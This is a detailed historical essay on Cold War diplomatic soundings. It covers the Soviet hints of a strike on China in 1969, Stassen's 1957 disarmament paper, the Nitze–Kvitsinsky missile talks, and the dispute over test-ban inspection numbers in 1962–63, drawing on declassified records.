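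In August 1969, Boris Davydov, a KGB officer with a diplomatic post, asked William Stearman, a State Department expert on Vietnam, how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear weapons facilities. They spoke on 18 August, five days after a particularly bloody clash on the Sino-Soviet border. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001), an annotated collection of declassified documents, includes Stearman's record of the conversation. American officials had raised a similar idea in the early 1960s, when they asked Moscow about joint action against the Chinese programme.

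Other Soviet officials said similar things. In Tehran, a Soviet general told an American that Moscow "would not hesitate" to use nuclear weapons if China attacked with major forces. At the UN, the diplomat Arkady Shevchenko said the Chinese were wrong to think the Kremlin would not use large nuclear weapons. Shevchenko later defected and portrayed himself in his memoirs as much less hawkish. He may have been repeating an official line at the UN, or he may have been trying to improve his reputation in the memoirs. On 16 September, Louis wrote in the London *Evening News* about the possibility of a Soviet strike on China's nuclear test site. Only his article was strictly a trial balloon, because Davydov had asked his question in private.

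American officials disagreed about what Davydov's question meant. The State Department called it a "curiosity" and put the chance of a Soviet attack on the nuclear sites at less than even. Henry Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in the margin of a staff paper: "I disagree with State analysis. Soviets would not ask such questions lightly." The French foreign minister, Maurice Schumann, told Nixon that Moscow was trying to "scare China stiff" to force it to negotiate. By the end of September Kissinger had moved towards a similar view, warning Nixon that the Soviets were using the Americans to create an impression "that we are being consulted in secret". Burr leaves open whether Davydov was helping to intimidate China, testing American reactions to a real plan, or both. The Soviet records that might settle the question have not come to light.

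According to CNA, an American defence research organisation, Chinese leaders dismissed the first nuclear hints but began to take the threat seriously late in the summer. On 27 August the director of the CIA, Richard Helms, told journalists that Moscow had been asking other governments how they would react to a strike. Beijing thus learned through the American press what Soviet officials had been asking in private. The next day Mao Zedong approved an order that sped up war preparations along the border. On 11 September the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, met Kosygin at Beijing airport. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger offered Nixon several explanations for the meeting, including fear of a Soviet strike. Within weeks China agreed to border talks and dropped its demand about the unequal treaties, and CIA analysts concluded that Beijing had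 "flinched".

The hints were not the only cause. Zhou had already told a Pakistani visitor in July or early August that he feared a pre-emptive attack, and the Soviet build-up on the border was alarming in itself. A Chinese account reported by the South China Morning Post credits Nixon's intervention with averting a Soviet nuclear attack, but the American documents do not support this. The strongest step Burr describes against a strike is Kissinger's request to let diplomats deplore the reports of a Soviet plan, and it is unclear whether the instruction ever went out.

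The Soviet campaign succeeded in making formal talks possible, but it also gave China a stronger reason to pursue better relations with the United States. American officials had noticed in August that China's hints of interest in better relations often came with urgent worries about a Soviet attack. That autumn Nixon withdrew a destroyer patrol from the Taiwan Strait and told China so through Pakistan, and Beijing responded by releasing two Americans whose yacht had strayed into its waters. Moscow did not start this rapprochement, since China had already responded warmly in autumn 1968 to an American proposal for talks, according to the Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement*.

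These soundings were about the use of force. Davydov proposed no terms to the Americans and asked only whether they would stand aside while Moscow attacked a third country. Silence was therefore riskier than it is when a rival floats a limit. Two of Kissinger's staff worried that Moscow might take it for consent, and academic advisers urged the State Department to "avoid any whiff of collusion". A government that wants to frighten a neighbour gains when its private threat appears in the newspapers, whereas one that secretly offers to accept eight inspections loses if the number leaks.

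### Telling a question from a propaganda line

A trial balloon is more informative if it contains something the rival could accept. Rapacki named a zone, the duties of each government inside it and the kinds of inspection, whereas Louis's article set out no terms. Detail is not enough, however, since the Soviet Union's public offers on missiles in 1982–83 contained exact numbers and still served largely to sway voters in Western Europe.

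A private follow-up is better evidence that a public proposal is serious. Rapacki spoke to three Western ambassadors in December 1957 and offered further talks when he sent the memorandum on 14 February. Yet he planned to publish the text on 19 February, which left NATO governments five days to reply before their voters could read it. Kennedy's June 1963 speech was easier to interpret because he was exchanging secret messages with Khrushchev at the time.

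Whether the sender would have welcomed a yes is the most telling evidence about a trial balloon, and the hardest to get. In 1958 Poland would have gained a good deal if its proposal had been accepted. By the early 1960s its diplomats expected a refusal and found the plan useful anyway, so the same proposal had become closer to propaganda. In 1969 Moscow stood to gain from either answer, because American approval would have freed it to act and American alarm helped to frighten Beijing. Public calls to slow AI raise the same doubt about the speaker's intent when the speaker would also gain from a refusal.

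A rival can test whether a trial balloon is serious with little effort by asking detailed questions, since a government that only wants praise will have trouble answering them. The Polish government had hoped for such questions. In instructions of 7 May 1958, now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, it told its diplomats that the Americans would have done better to ask about anything they found unclear. In their note, the Americans had instead argued that existing technology could not detect nuclear weapons. Winiewicz (1958), in *Record of Conversation with US Ambassador on May 3, 1958*, complained that the note paid too little attention to the inspections Poland had proposed.

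## Private proposals by negotiators: 1957, 1982 and 1983

Negotiators who meet every week can privately ask each other the detailed questions that Rapacki's diplomats had hoped for. They can also sketch a complete agreement and see how the other side reacts. Typically, one of them describes a package on a walk or over dinner, calling it his own idea, and both men then report it to their governments. If both governments like it, they can adopt it as an official proposal. If either dislikes it, that government can drop the idea without refusing an offer, because no government has made one.

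A package also hides a fallback position better than a single concession does. If a negotiator says that his government might settle for eight inspections provided that the rival scraps a certain missile, he reveals only that his government might accept the whole bargain.

A negotiator who claims to speak only for himself sometimes has his government's approval. At other times he really is speaking for himself and has to persuade his government afterwards. His counterpart often cannot tell which is true, and the difference matters a great deal. If the government approved the package beforehand, it would probably accept those terms. If it did not, the counterpart has learned only what one diplomat thinks he can persuade his government to accept.

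### Stassen's informal paper, 1957

In the spring of 1957 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada were negotiating in London, in a subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission. Harold Stassen led the American delegation and Valerian Zorin the Soviet one. Eisenhower made the main decisions on a new American position on 25 May. Five days later the acting secretary of state, Christian Herter (1957), reminded Stassen in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* that the president expected to see an agreed text before detailed negotiations began. The next day, 31 May, Stassen read Zorin a sixteen-page paper and gave him a copy.

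The State Department later published the paper as Stassen's *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee*. In it he proposed that the two countries cut their armed forces to 2.5 million men each. If inspection worked, they could go to 2.1 million and eventually to 1.7 million, but no lower. He was prepared to consider a ten-month halt to nuclear tests, starting before anyone had built a system to detect tests. In return, the Soviet Union would have to consider ending its military production of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons) in 1959. Countries that had not yet made nuclear weapons would promise never to do so.

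Stassen had given NATO's council a general report on the talks on 29 May but had not told it that he was about to hand Zorin a text. Macmillan found out on 1 June. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode includes his protest to Eisenhower. Britain was only beginning to build up its nuclear force, and an early end to production would have halted that build-up. Macmillan also warned that once the Russians had a document, they dealt with it "like a dog with a bone" and never gave up any part that helped them.

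Allies who learn of a private paper at second hand are likely to hear a worse version of it. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, heard about Stassen's paper from the French. O'Shaughnessy, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany*, describes a two-hour meeting on 5 June that began with "a long tirade". Adenauer called the paper a complete sell-out and thought it would damage him in the coming election campaign, because he had publicly described American policy differently. He also believed that Stassen had offered to give up all American bases. Stassen had written only that the two sides might examine reducing the number of air bases, with the consent of the host countries.

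Stassen (1957) defended himself with some skill in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*. He wrote that the Western delegations had agreed on the need to start talking informally with the Soviets, and that the French delegate, Jules Moch, had approved the conversation in advance. He explained that he had left a copy because a purely oral message might have changed its meaning in translation. If the Soviets used the paper only for propaganda, he argued, that would be "a cheap and quick way" to learn that they were not serious. This fairly describes the purpose of a sounding, but much of the harm fell on Macmillan and Adenauer, whom Stassen had not asked.

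Dulles (1957), in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, told Stassen on 4 June that he had exceeded his authority "both as to substance and procedure". According to the State Department, Dulles told Macmillan by telephone the next day that Stassen had orders to get the paper back or to make clear that it was not an authorised statement. The two men also considered passing it off as "just talk". The paper would have been hard to disown because it was in writing and opened by citing Eisenhower's decisions and saying that Stassen's delegation had authority to resume negotiations.

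The quarrel with Britain took about four weeks to resolve. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1957), dated 26 June, Eisenhower welcomed Macmillan's decision to join in presenting the American proposals and reaffirmed an earlier understanding about Britain's nuclear weapons.

The West also gained a concession on 7 June, a week after Stassen met Zorin, when the Soviet Union agreed to inspection stations on its own territory to monitor a halt in testing, according to *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. Hansard (1957) records that the four Western delegations publicly welcomed the concession in July. Stassen took credit for it in *Letter From the President’s Special Assistant (Stassen) to the Secretary of State*. He may deserve some, but a week is a short time to change Soviet policy on inspection, and the Soviet leaders may well have had the concession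 ready and taken the first chance to use it.

According to Hansard, the Soviet government later rejected the joint Western proposals. The United Nations record shows that at the end of the London talks Zorin refused to set a date for another meeting. By September Dulles and Stassen were openly at odds. In *Letter From the Secretary of State to the President*, Dulles complained that Stassen wanted an agreement "on almost any terms" and that two-sided talks with Moscow would damage the alliance. Stassen left his post in February 1958. Dulles was objecting to a newer memorandum by then, so the May paper was probably only part of the reason.

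### The missile talks and the zero option

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to install 572 American missiles from late 1983 and to negotiate in the meantime. The missiles would include 464 cruise missiles, which fly low and slowly, and 108 Pershing IIs, which could hit targets deep in the Soviet Union from West Germany in less than ten minutes. The Pershing IIs worried Moscow most, because its leaders might not have time to react.

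President Ronald Reagan made the first American offer publicly in November 1981, proposing that the United States cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and its older SS-4s and SS-5s. Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* and its companion pages trace this "zero option" to Europe and credit an assistant secretary of defence, Richard Perle, with extending it to SS-20s in Asia. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of the Paul Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, reports that the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told the National Security Council that the Soviets would "certainly reject" the offer and that the United States would look good either way. Nitze, the chief American negotiator, met the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, on the day of the announcement, and Dobrynin said he could not believe that Reagan was serious.

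The Soviet Union answered with public offers of its own. Time describes a plan to cut each side's medium-range missiles and bombers in Europe from 1,000 to 600 by 1985 and to 300 by 1990. Moscow counted British and French weapons on the Western side, and the plan left no room for the new American missiles. So each government was publicly asking the other side to give up the weapons that side most wanted to keep.

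### The walk in the woods, July 1982

Nitze thought time was on Moscow's side, since protests and elections might make West European governments lose their nerve. He also had a loose instruction to explore any chance of significant movement. In July 1982 he and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, drove to the hills outside Geneva and went for a walk.

He had brought four papers, which neither the White House nor the State Department had cleared. The first explained why they needed a complete package. The second set out his assumptions, beginning with the assumption that the Soviets would not accept the zero option. The third listed possible concessions to Soviet concerns, and the fourth contained fifteen elements of a compromise. The two men sat on a pile of logs while Kvitsinsky read the papers and commented on them.

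The package allowed each side 75 missile launchers in Europe. The Soviet Union would keep 75 SS-20s, with 225 warheads, and the United States would have 75 cruise-missile launchers with four missiles each, or 300 warheads, but no Pershing IIs. The Soviet Union could keep at most 90 SS-20s in Asia. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategy To Derail US INF Deployment* (1983), 243 SS-20s faced Western Europe a few months later, so Moscow would have had to remove more than two thirds of them. Thomas Graham, a lawyer on Nitze's delegation, remembers that British and French missiles would not have counted.

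Nitze briefed the White House on 27 July. Two days later Richard Boverie, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, wrote that Nitze had "strayed way off the reservation". Boverie feared that allies who had publicly defended the zero option would accuse the administration of double-dealing. He also thought that Nitze might have undercut the zero option just by discussing an alternative. Pentagon officials went further and argued in a memo of 20 August that the president could now only negotiate down from Nitze's package.

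Graham gave an inside account of the decision in a 2001 interview published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST). At first the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured the package and Reagan was well disposed to it. Perle, who had been out of town, returned and got Weinberger to ask for another meeting, where Weinberger attacked the plan. Reagan then told Nitze to let the Soviets know that he was "one tough son of a bitch". Perle rebuked Nitze as "an inveterate problem solver". Graham admired Nitze and was speaking nineteen years later, so he may have made the events sound more clear-cut than they were.

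Peter Swiers, a State Department official whose interview ADST published alongside Graham's, opposed the package for better reasons than Perle's. Inspectors would struggle to count mobile missiles that either side could hide, whereas under a total ban a single sighting would prove a violation. Washington had also persuaded its allies to commit to the zero option. Jimmy Carter had similarly persuaded allies to support the neutron bomb, then reversed himself and left the West German chancellor politically exposed.

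Reagan's formal decision came on 15 September in the White House directive *Private INF Exchange* (1982). American negotiators were to keep pressing for zero but leave the private channel open. If the Soviets replied through it, the negotiators would tell them that the United States could not give up the Pershing II while the Soviet Union kept fast ballistic missiles. The objection was reasonable, since the package would have matched slow American missiles against fast Soviet ones. Because the negotiators had worked out the package privately, Reagan could turn it down without refusing a Soviet offer and still hear what Moscow thought of it.

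Moscow did not like the plan either. Edward Rowny, who led the parallel talks on long-range weapons, recalls in the Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the Soviets turned it down before Washington did. To accept it, Soviet leaders would have had to concede that NATO could deploy new missiles, in response to an offer from a negotiator whose government might disown him. That was probably reason enough to refuse, even if they had liked the terms.

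### A senator, a counter-offer and the leaks

Nitze went back to Geneva in September with strict limits on informal bargaining. In November Kvitsinsky privately described a new Soviet idea to him. Walter Pincus reported in The Washington Post on 18 January 1983 that Nitze could not explore it properly himself, so he used a visiting Democratic senator, Gary Hart of Colorado, to help find out the details. Hart did not work for Reagan, so his questions could not imply that the administration was willing to change its position. But Nitze had no authority to follow up the answers, and few negotiators will reveal their limits to someone who can't reveal anything in return. A State Department spokesman told Pincus that Nitze had always been free to explore Soviet flexibility, but would not say whether he could show any on the American side.

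On 21 December the new Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, made the idea public. The Soviet Union would keep 162 launchers facing Europe, the same number as Britain and France had between them, and the United States would deploy nothing. Pincus's sources traced the offer to the summer's informal talks, but the link is loose. Andropov's figure was more than twice the 75 in Nitze's package, and his plan allowed no American cruise missiles. The two plans mainly shared a cut in the SS-20 force, which under Andropov's would lose about a third of its European launchers. The CIA did think that Moscow might eventually insist on a ban on the Pershing II while "grudgingly accepting" some cruise missiles, which is close to the outline of Nitze's package, but the Soviets never offered this.

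The secret lasted about five months. Eugene Rostow, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and Nitze's superior, confirmed the talks to *The Washington Post* in December and called the package "generally promising". The White House dismissed him in January, and *The New York Times* then published details of the walk and gave it as one reason for his dismissal. The leak came at a bad moment for NATO. *The Baltimore Sun* reported that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, was in Bonn that week, at the start of a West German election campaign, urging voters to reject the missiles. West Germans could now read that an American negotiator had found a compromise, which his government had kept secret and dropped.

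At the end of March 1983 Reagan offered to accept a reduced number of American missiles if the Soviet Union cut its warheads to an equal level worldwide, with zero still the final goal. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984* presents this change of position as Nitze's approach becoming American policy. Nitze's package had shown the White House what an intermediate deal might look like, but Reagan's advisers already thought they could not defend zero alone for much longer, and the allies wanted movement. The new offer also kept the Pershing II, which made it harder on Moscow than Nitze's package.

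### The walk in the park, November 1983

NATO's deployment was due to begin that November. On 26 October Andropov offered to cut the SS-20s facing Europe to about 140, and to stop adding to the 117 in Asia, if NATO cancelled its entire deployment. Kvitsinsky was dining at Nitze's apartment that evening and suggested that the Americans propose equal reductions instead. According to Time's *A Soviet Walkout* (1983), which relies largely on the American side, NATO would give up all 572 of its planned single-warhead missiles and the Soviet Union would remove 572 warheads, leaving it with 120 SS-20s.

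The bargain was less equal than it sounded. Cutting the SS-20s from 243 to 120 would have removed 369 warheads. The other 203 would presumably have come from the SS-4s, old single-warhead missiles that the Soviet Union was likely to retire anyway. The United States would have had no new missiles in Europe.

At a Soviet embassy reception a few days later, Nitze asked whether there was room for a reduction of, say, 472 missiles, which would leave the United States with 100 rather than none. Kvitsinsky replied, "It is 572 or nothing."

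On 12 November Kvitsinsky telephoned late at night and asked to meet the next day in Geneva's Botanic Garden. This time he said he was acting on instructions. If the United States proposed equal reductions of 572, his government would accept and would set aside, for the time being, its demand to count British and French forces. Moscow had authorised the message but wanted Washington to make the offer. Nitze answered that his government would not turn a Soviet proposal into an American one.

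Nitze immediately saw that if the Soviets presented the idea as his and Washington then rejected it, Europeans would conclude that Washington had disowned its negotiator a second time. On his advice, American officials warned the allied governments on 15 November. Two days later, according to Time, Soviet ambassadors in London, The Hague, Brussels, Rome and Bonn delivered letters saying that Nitze had proposed cutting the SS-20s in Europe to 120 in exchange for cancelling the whole NATO deployment. The letters left out the Soviet concession on British and French forces. When Nitze confronted him on 19 November, Kvitsinsky insisted that it had been an American proposal and left saying, "Everything is finished."

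The warning limited the damage. The West German parliament, where the governing coalition had a secure majority, approved the missiles on 22 November after a bitter debate, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day. *Time* leaves open whether Kvitsinsky had made an honest last effort that his government then disowned or had set a trap. The omission from the ambassadors' letters points to a trap, at least by the people who wrote them, because anyone honestly reporting an American offer would have had no reason to hide what Moscow was giving in return. A White House staff paper from earlier that year, the Reagan Library's *Soviet Public Diplomacy on INF* (1983), had judged that Moscow wanted to stop the deployment rather than reduce it. Still, Kvitsinsky may have believed part of what he said. Nitze had asked about equal cuts of 472, and his question could easily have been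 reported as a proposal.

By the test used here, the walk in the park backfired on both governments. It ended what trust the two negotiators had in each other, and the Soviet Union gained nothing from it in the West German vote.

### Whether a disowned offer becomes the new starting point

Macmillan in 1957 and the Pentagon officials in 1982 made similar predictions that even if a government disowned an offer, its rival would know the terms and bargain from there. The table compares the main missile offers, using figures from the CIA and Time where available.

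| Offer | Soviet missiles facing Europe | New American missiles in Europe | SS-20s in Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan, November 1981 | None | None | None |
| Nitze and Kvitsinsky, July 1982 | 75 launchers | 75 cruise-missile launchers, no Pershing II | At most 90 |
| Andropov, December 1982 | 162 launchers | None | Moscow could move launchers there |
| Reagan, March 1983 | Fewer, with equal warheads worldwide | Fewer, including Pershing IIs | Part of the worldwide total |
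| Kvitsinsky, November 1983 | 120 SS-20s | None | Frozen, under Andropov's October offer |
| Treaty, 1987 | None | None | None |

The prediction was wrong about 1982. Reagan returned to the zero option in September, and when he later compromised, he asked for more than Nitze had. Soviet negotiators did not bargain from Nitze's terms either. They kept demanding that the United States deploy nothing, probably because they hoped that West European voters would stop the deployment without Soviet concessions.

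Better evidence for the rule comes from 1957, although it concerns an official proposal. In 1952 the United States, Britain and France had proposed limiting the largest armies to between 1 and 1.5 million men. Five years later Soviet negotiators were still asking for those numbers, and Stassen told Dulles that his own paper would at last let the Americans "get rid of" them. Rivals evidently remember concessions for years. They may remember an unauthorised one less well, or trust it less, because they know the government never stood behind it.

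Nitze had offered terms during the walk in the woods that his government then rejected, so it was easy to believe that he had done so again. The Soviet letters of November 1983 depended on this, because a negotiator's first unauthorised offer makes it easier for the other side to invent a second.

### The 1982 package and the 1987 treaty

When talks resumed in March 1985, the American missiles were in Europe and Mikhail Gorbachev was taking power in Moscow. The central term of the 1987 INF Treaty was the zero option, which Weinberger had expected the Soviets to refuse. The treaty eliminated 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles, including every Pershing II and SS-20.

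There is little evidence that the package helped. Graham says the 1982 terms left out the British and French forces, as the 1987 treaty later did, so the walk may have been the first sign that Moscow could accept a deal that did not count them. But Andropov tied his next offer to those forces, and the Soviets dropped the demand only in a November 1983 message, which they then misreported. Reagan's preferences hardly changed either. *U.S. Approach to INF Negotiations* (1983), a White House directive from that September, still described eliminating the whole class of missiles as the best outcome.

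Rowny argued that the package would have done harm if it had succeeded, because he thought the United States would never have got a satisfactory treaty once the Pershing II was gone. ADST's introduction to the interviews supports him in part, since it attributes the treaty to NATO's unity, to Gorbachev and to Moscow's wish to be rid of the Pershing II. Graham thought that the package would have settled the matter in 1982 "on very favorable terms to us". Both could be right, since the package would have removed most of the SS-20s facing Europe years earlier and might have avoided the Soviet walkout, but would have left 75 of them there and up to 90 in Asia, with no agreed way to count them. It would also have removed the weapon that Moscow later made its largest concessions to eliminate. Neither government adopted the package, and it contributed very little to the 1987 treaty.

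## A number misheard: the test-ban inspections of 1962-63

Stassen left his paper with Zorin in 1957 partly because he feared that a spoken message would change in translation. In the autumn of 1962 another American negotiator, Arthur Dean, discussed with the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, how many times a year foreign inspectors could enter the Soviet Union to find out whether a tremor had been a nuclear test. Dean left nothing in writing. He insisted afterwards that he had said eight to ten, but Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that Dean had said two to four. The dispute soured the most promising talks of the period on a ban on all testing.

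### Why the two governments counted inspections

An underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, seismic waves were the only initial sign of such a test, and they were harder to interpret than the signs of other tests. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met at the Conference of Experts in Geneva to work out how well instruments could detect tests. As Burr and Montford describe it, they agreed that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and how anyone would decide to send inspectors.

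The consensus lasted only a few months. After an American test series that autumn, US Air Force analysts concluded that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes, and small earthquakes more common, than the experts had thought. Washington announced this in January 1959, and Soviet delegates called it a diversion. They were right to challenge the earthquake figures, which were far too high, but the Air Force kept the work so secret that nobody found the error for several years. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth 1998) describes a technical conference in the late 1950s where American and Soviet scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and data.

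In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested that the two sides agree on a fixed number of inspections, so that they would not have to vote on each one. He named no figure and wrote only that "no large number would be necessary". According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three in August 1960, when the United States was asking for twenty. It withdrew the offer in November 1961.

Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, explained that the Americans based their figure on inspecting about one in five of the tremors that instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists had estimated no more than sixty such tremors a year, which gave twelve inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, and a hundred a year would give twenty inspections.

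Suppose that instruments record sixty unexplained tremors in a year, five of them secret tests, and that inspectors choose at random and always recognise a test. With a quota of three inspections, they would catch at least one of the five about 23% of the time. With seven they would do so 47% of the time, and with ten, 61%. Real inspectors would do better because they would choose the most suspicious tremors. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later played down these differences. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (1986), he said that most of his colleagues never expected to carry out even one inspection. They wanted the quota mainly so that the treaty's opponents at home could not say that the Russians were cheating undetected.

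### A loose remark and the black boxes

By 1962 the talks had moved to a conference of eighteen countries in Geneva, with five members from each bloc and eight non-aligned ones, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016). Dean, who led the American delegation, reportedly said on arriving at the Geneva airport on 14 July that new research might make detection stations inside the Soviet Union unnecessary. According to the State Department, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the acting head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reminded him of the official position the same day.

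A month later Dean, Wiesner and Adrian Fisher of the same agency met Kuznetsov privately in Dean's hotel room. According to their report, the State Department's *Disto 727 from Geneva, August 16*, Kuznetsov called the inspection problem "entirely political" and turned down Wiesner's offer to send scientists to Moscow. The Americans cabled home that there was now "no misunderstanding of position in either direction". Llewellyn Thompson, the outgoing American ambassador in Moscow, had just spent five hours with Khrushchev. According to the State Department, Thompson expected Khrushchev to accept one or two inspections a year at most and probably none, chiefly because Khrushchev wanted to hide how weak his forces were.

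Scientists were looking for a way to manage with fewer inspectors. At the Pugwash conference in London that September, three American and three Soviet scientists signed a statement supporting a large network of unmanned recording stations, soon called black boxes. An international authority would check the sealed instruments and analyse their records, according to the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The black boxes were only a proposal in 1962, though private scientists would put seismic stations in both countries in the 1980s.

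Late in 1962 Wiesner assessed the idea for Kennedy. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, he estimated that 100 well-placed stations would cut the number of unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union from 75 a year to perhaps 20, and that six or ten stations might achieve half that reduction. Inspectors would have to check the stations, because a badly installed one could make an explosion look like an earthquake. He thought the United States could accept ten inspections "or possibly fewer", but could not imagine fewer than three being reasonable under any detection system.

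Wiesner's estimate shows how an American scientist could have mentioned three or four inspections in good faith while assuming a hundred black boxes. By Dean's rule of one inspection for every five unexplained tremors, twenty such tremors would call for only four inspections. Khrushchev later offered three inspections with three black boxes.

### Two conversations in New York

Dean and Kuznetsov were both in New York in autumn 1962 for the UN General Assembly. They met on 30 October, just after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and again on 7 November. Alexander Akalovsky of the State Department went with Dean, and there was no interpreter. On American instructions, Dean had until then avoided naming a quota, because he saw no point in discussing numbers before Moscow had accepted the principle of inspection.

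Two American accounts agree on Dean's number but disagree on what Kuznetsov said. The first is Dean's letter of February 1963, written after Kuznetsov had publicly attributed a low number to him. The second is a statement that William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made to the Geneva conference in March. Its text is in the State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11*.

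| | Dean's letter | Foster's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Kuznetsov, 30 October | Asked whether the United States could accept two or three inspections at Soviet invitation | Called inspection unnecessary and unacceptable |
| Dean, 30 October | Answered "emphatically no" | Spoke of a small number and gave no figure |
| Kuznetsov, 7 November | Read out Khrushchev's demand for at most two or three, by invitation | Read out a position that excluded any inspection |
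| Dean, 7 November | Asked for about eight to ten | Said the United States might accept eight to ten |

The difference may come from how each man defined an inspection. The Americans wanted inspections that the Soviet government could not refuse, and Foster may not have counted visits by invitation. Dean found Kuznetsov's wording so hedged that he could not tell whether inspectors would have a right to come. Even so, two senior Americans gave incompatible descriptions of the Soviet position at the same meeting.

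Dean's account contains several low numbers besides those he attributed to Kuznetsov. He argued that a quota of two or three would in practice mean a single inspection, because nobody would dare use up the last one before the year ended. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* adds that, by Dean's account, only two of the eight to ten inspections would have to be in areas without earthquakes. A listener working in a second language could have taken the number "two" from that remark.

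Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet official who had attended the second meeting with Kuznetsov, afterward asked Akalovsky what Dean had said about inspections. Timerbaev repeated "eight to ten", and Akalovsky confirmed it. If Foster's account is accurate, someone in the Soviet mission had the right figure six weeks before Khrushchev used the wrong one.

### Khrushchev's letter and the Soviet version

On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the Soviet Union would accept two or three inspections a year, and said that Dean had given a figure of two to four. This was a real concession for Khrushchev, whose government had rejected all inspection for a year. Kennedy answered on 28 December in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963). He welcomed Khrushchev's acceptance of the principle of inspection and said that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Kennedy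 had already come down from a range of twelve to twenty and had hoped Khrushchev would move by as much.

Kennedy also disowned the black boxes. Khrushchev had described them as a British proposal that the United States had accepted. Kennedy had heard that they were a Soviet proposal, and he wrote that the American signers had spoken only for themselves and were not seismologists. Khrushchev had mistaken a private statement by scientists for an official position. Since Moscow controlled what its scientists signed, he may have assumed that Washington did too.

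The fullest Soviet explanation comes through Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review* and co-chair of the anti-nuclear group SANE. Pope John XXIII had asked Cousins to see Khrushchev about relations with the Vatican, and Kennedy used the trip to send word that he wanted a test ban. According to Wittner's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, Cousins spent more than three hours with Khrushchev, five days before the letter of 19 December. Khrushchev then sent him to see the Soviet journalist Yuri Zhukov.

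Rusk recorded what Cousins told him in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*. According to Cousins, Zhukov said Khrushchev had been convinced that three inspections and three automatic stations would fully satisfy the Americans. As evidence, Zhukov claimed that Wiesner had told him two or three inspections would be enough. Kennedy's rejection had left Soviet leaders feeling "hoodwinked".

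This version has weaknesses. It passed from Zhukov to Cousins to Rusk before anyone recorded it, and it names Wiesner where Khrushchev had named Dean. Zhukov was in Washington on 31 October, and *Telegram from Soviet Ambasador to the USA A. Dobrynin* (Dobrynin and Zhukov, 1962) lists the people he called on that day, including Averell Harriman and the columnist Walter Lippmann. Wiesner is not on the list, though he and Zhukov could have met on another day.

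The dates are also hard to reconcile. Kennedy did not turn down Khrushchev's written offer until 28 December, probably about two weeks after Cousins spoke with Zhukov. Either Zhukov meant Dean's refusal on 7 November, which would support Dean's claim that Kuznetsov had already offered two or three inspections, or Rusk's note includes something Cousins heard later.

Nobody can now establish what Dean said on 30 October or what Wiesner told Zhukov, though Dean named no figure that day according to both American accounts. Kuznetsov may have misheard, reported what his superiors wanted to hear, or reported accurately, only for Khrushchev to use a convenient number anyway. The Soviet figure changed from a range of two to four in Khrushchev's letter to three in the claim that Foster relayed to Dean in February. More suspiciously, it was close to the three inspections that Moscow had offered in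 1960. Khrushchev may have heard his own old number in a vague phrase about a "small" quota.

There is some evidence that the grievance was sincere. In mid-1963, at an informal gathering outside Moscow, Kuznetsov spoke bitterly of his "failure" in disarmament. He said he had tried not to cause trouble for his friend Dean, but Dean had not done as much for him. The American ambassador, Foy Kohler, reported this in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, though he suspected that Kuznetsov's hard manner was partly deliberate. Kuznetsov would have had reason to feel bitter whether his report had misled his leader or he had taken the blame for his leader's tactic.

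### The damage, January to July 1963

At first Khrushchev did not act as if he had been cheated. On 28 December the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, told Harriman over dinner that only the number of inspections was left to settle, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, December 28, between Dobrynin and Harriman*. On 7 January Khrushchev agreed to move two of the proposed black boxes as Kennedy had asked, but he held to two or three inspections.

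Foster then held ten private meetings with Soviet envoys between 14 and 31 January. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records the third. Foster pointed out that Washington had halved its demand since 1959, while Moscow had never offered more than three inspections. The Soviet envoy Nikolai Fedorenko answered that the halving proved the earlier figure had no foundation. His colleague Semyon Tsarapkin said the Soviet Union would not let inspectors in eight to ten times a year. Foster also told them that the United States would explode a nuclear device underground in Nevada within days, and Fedorenko asked whether the talks were a cover for more tests.

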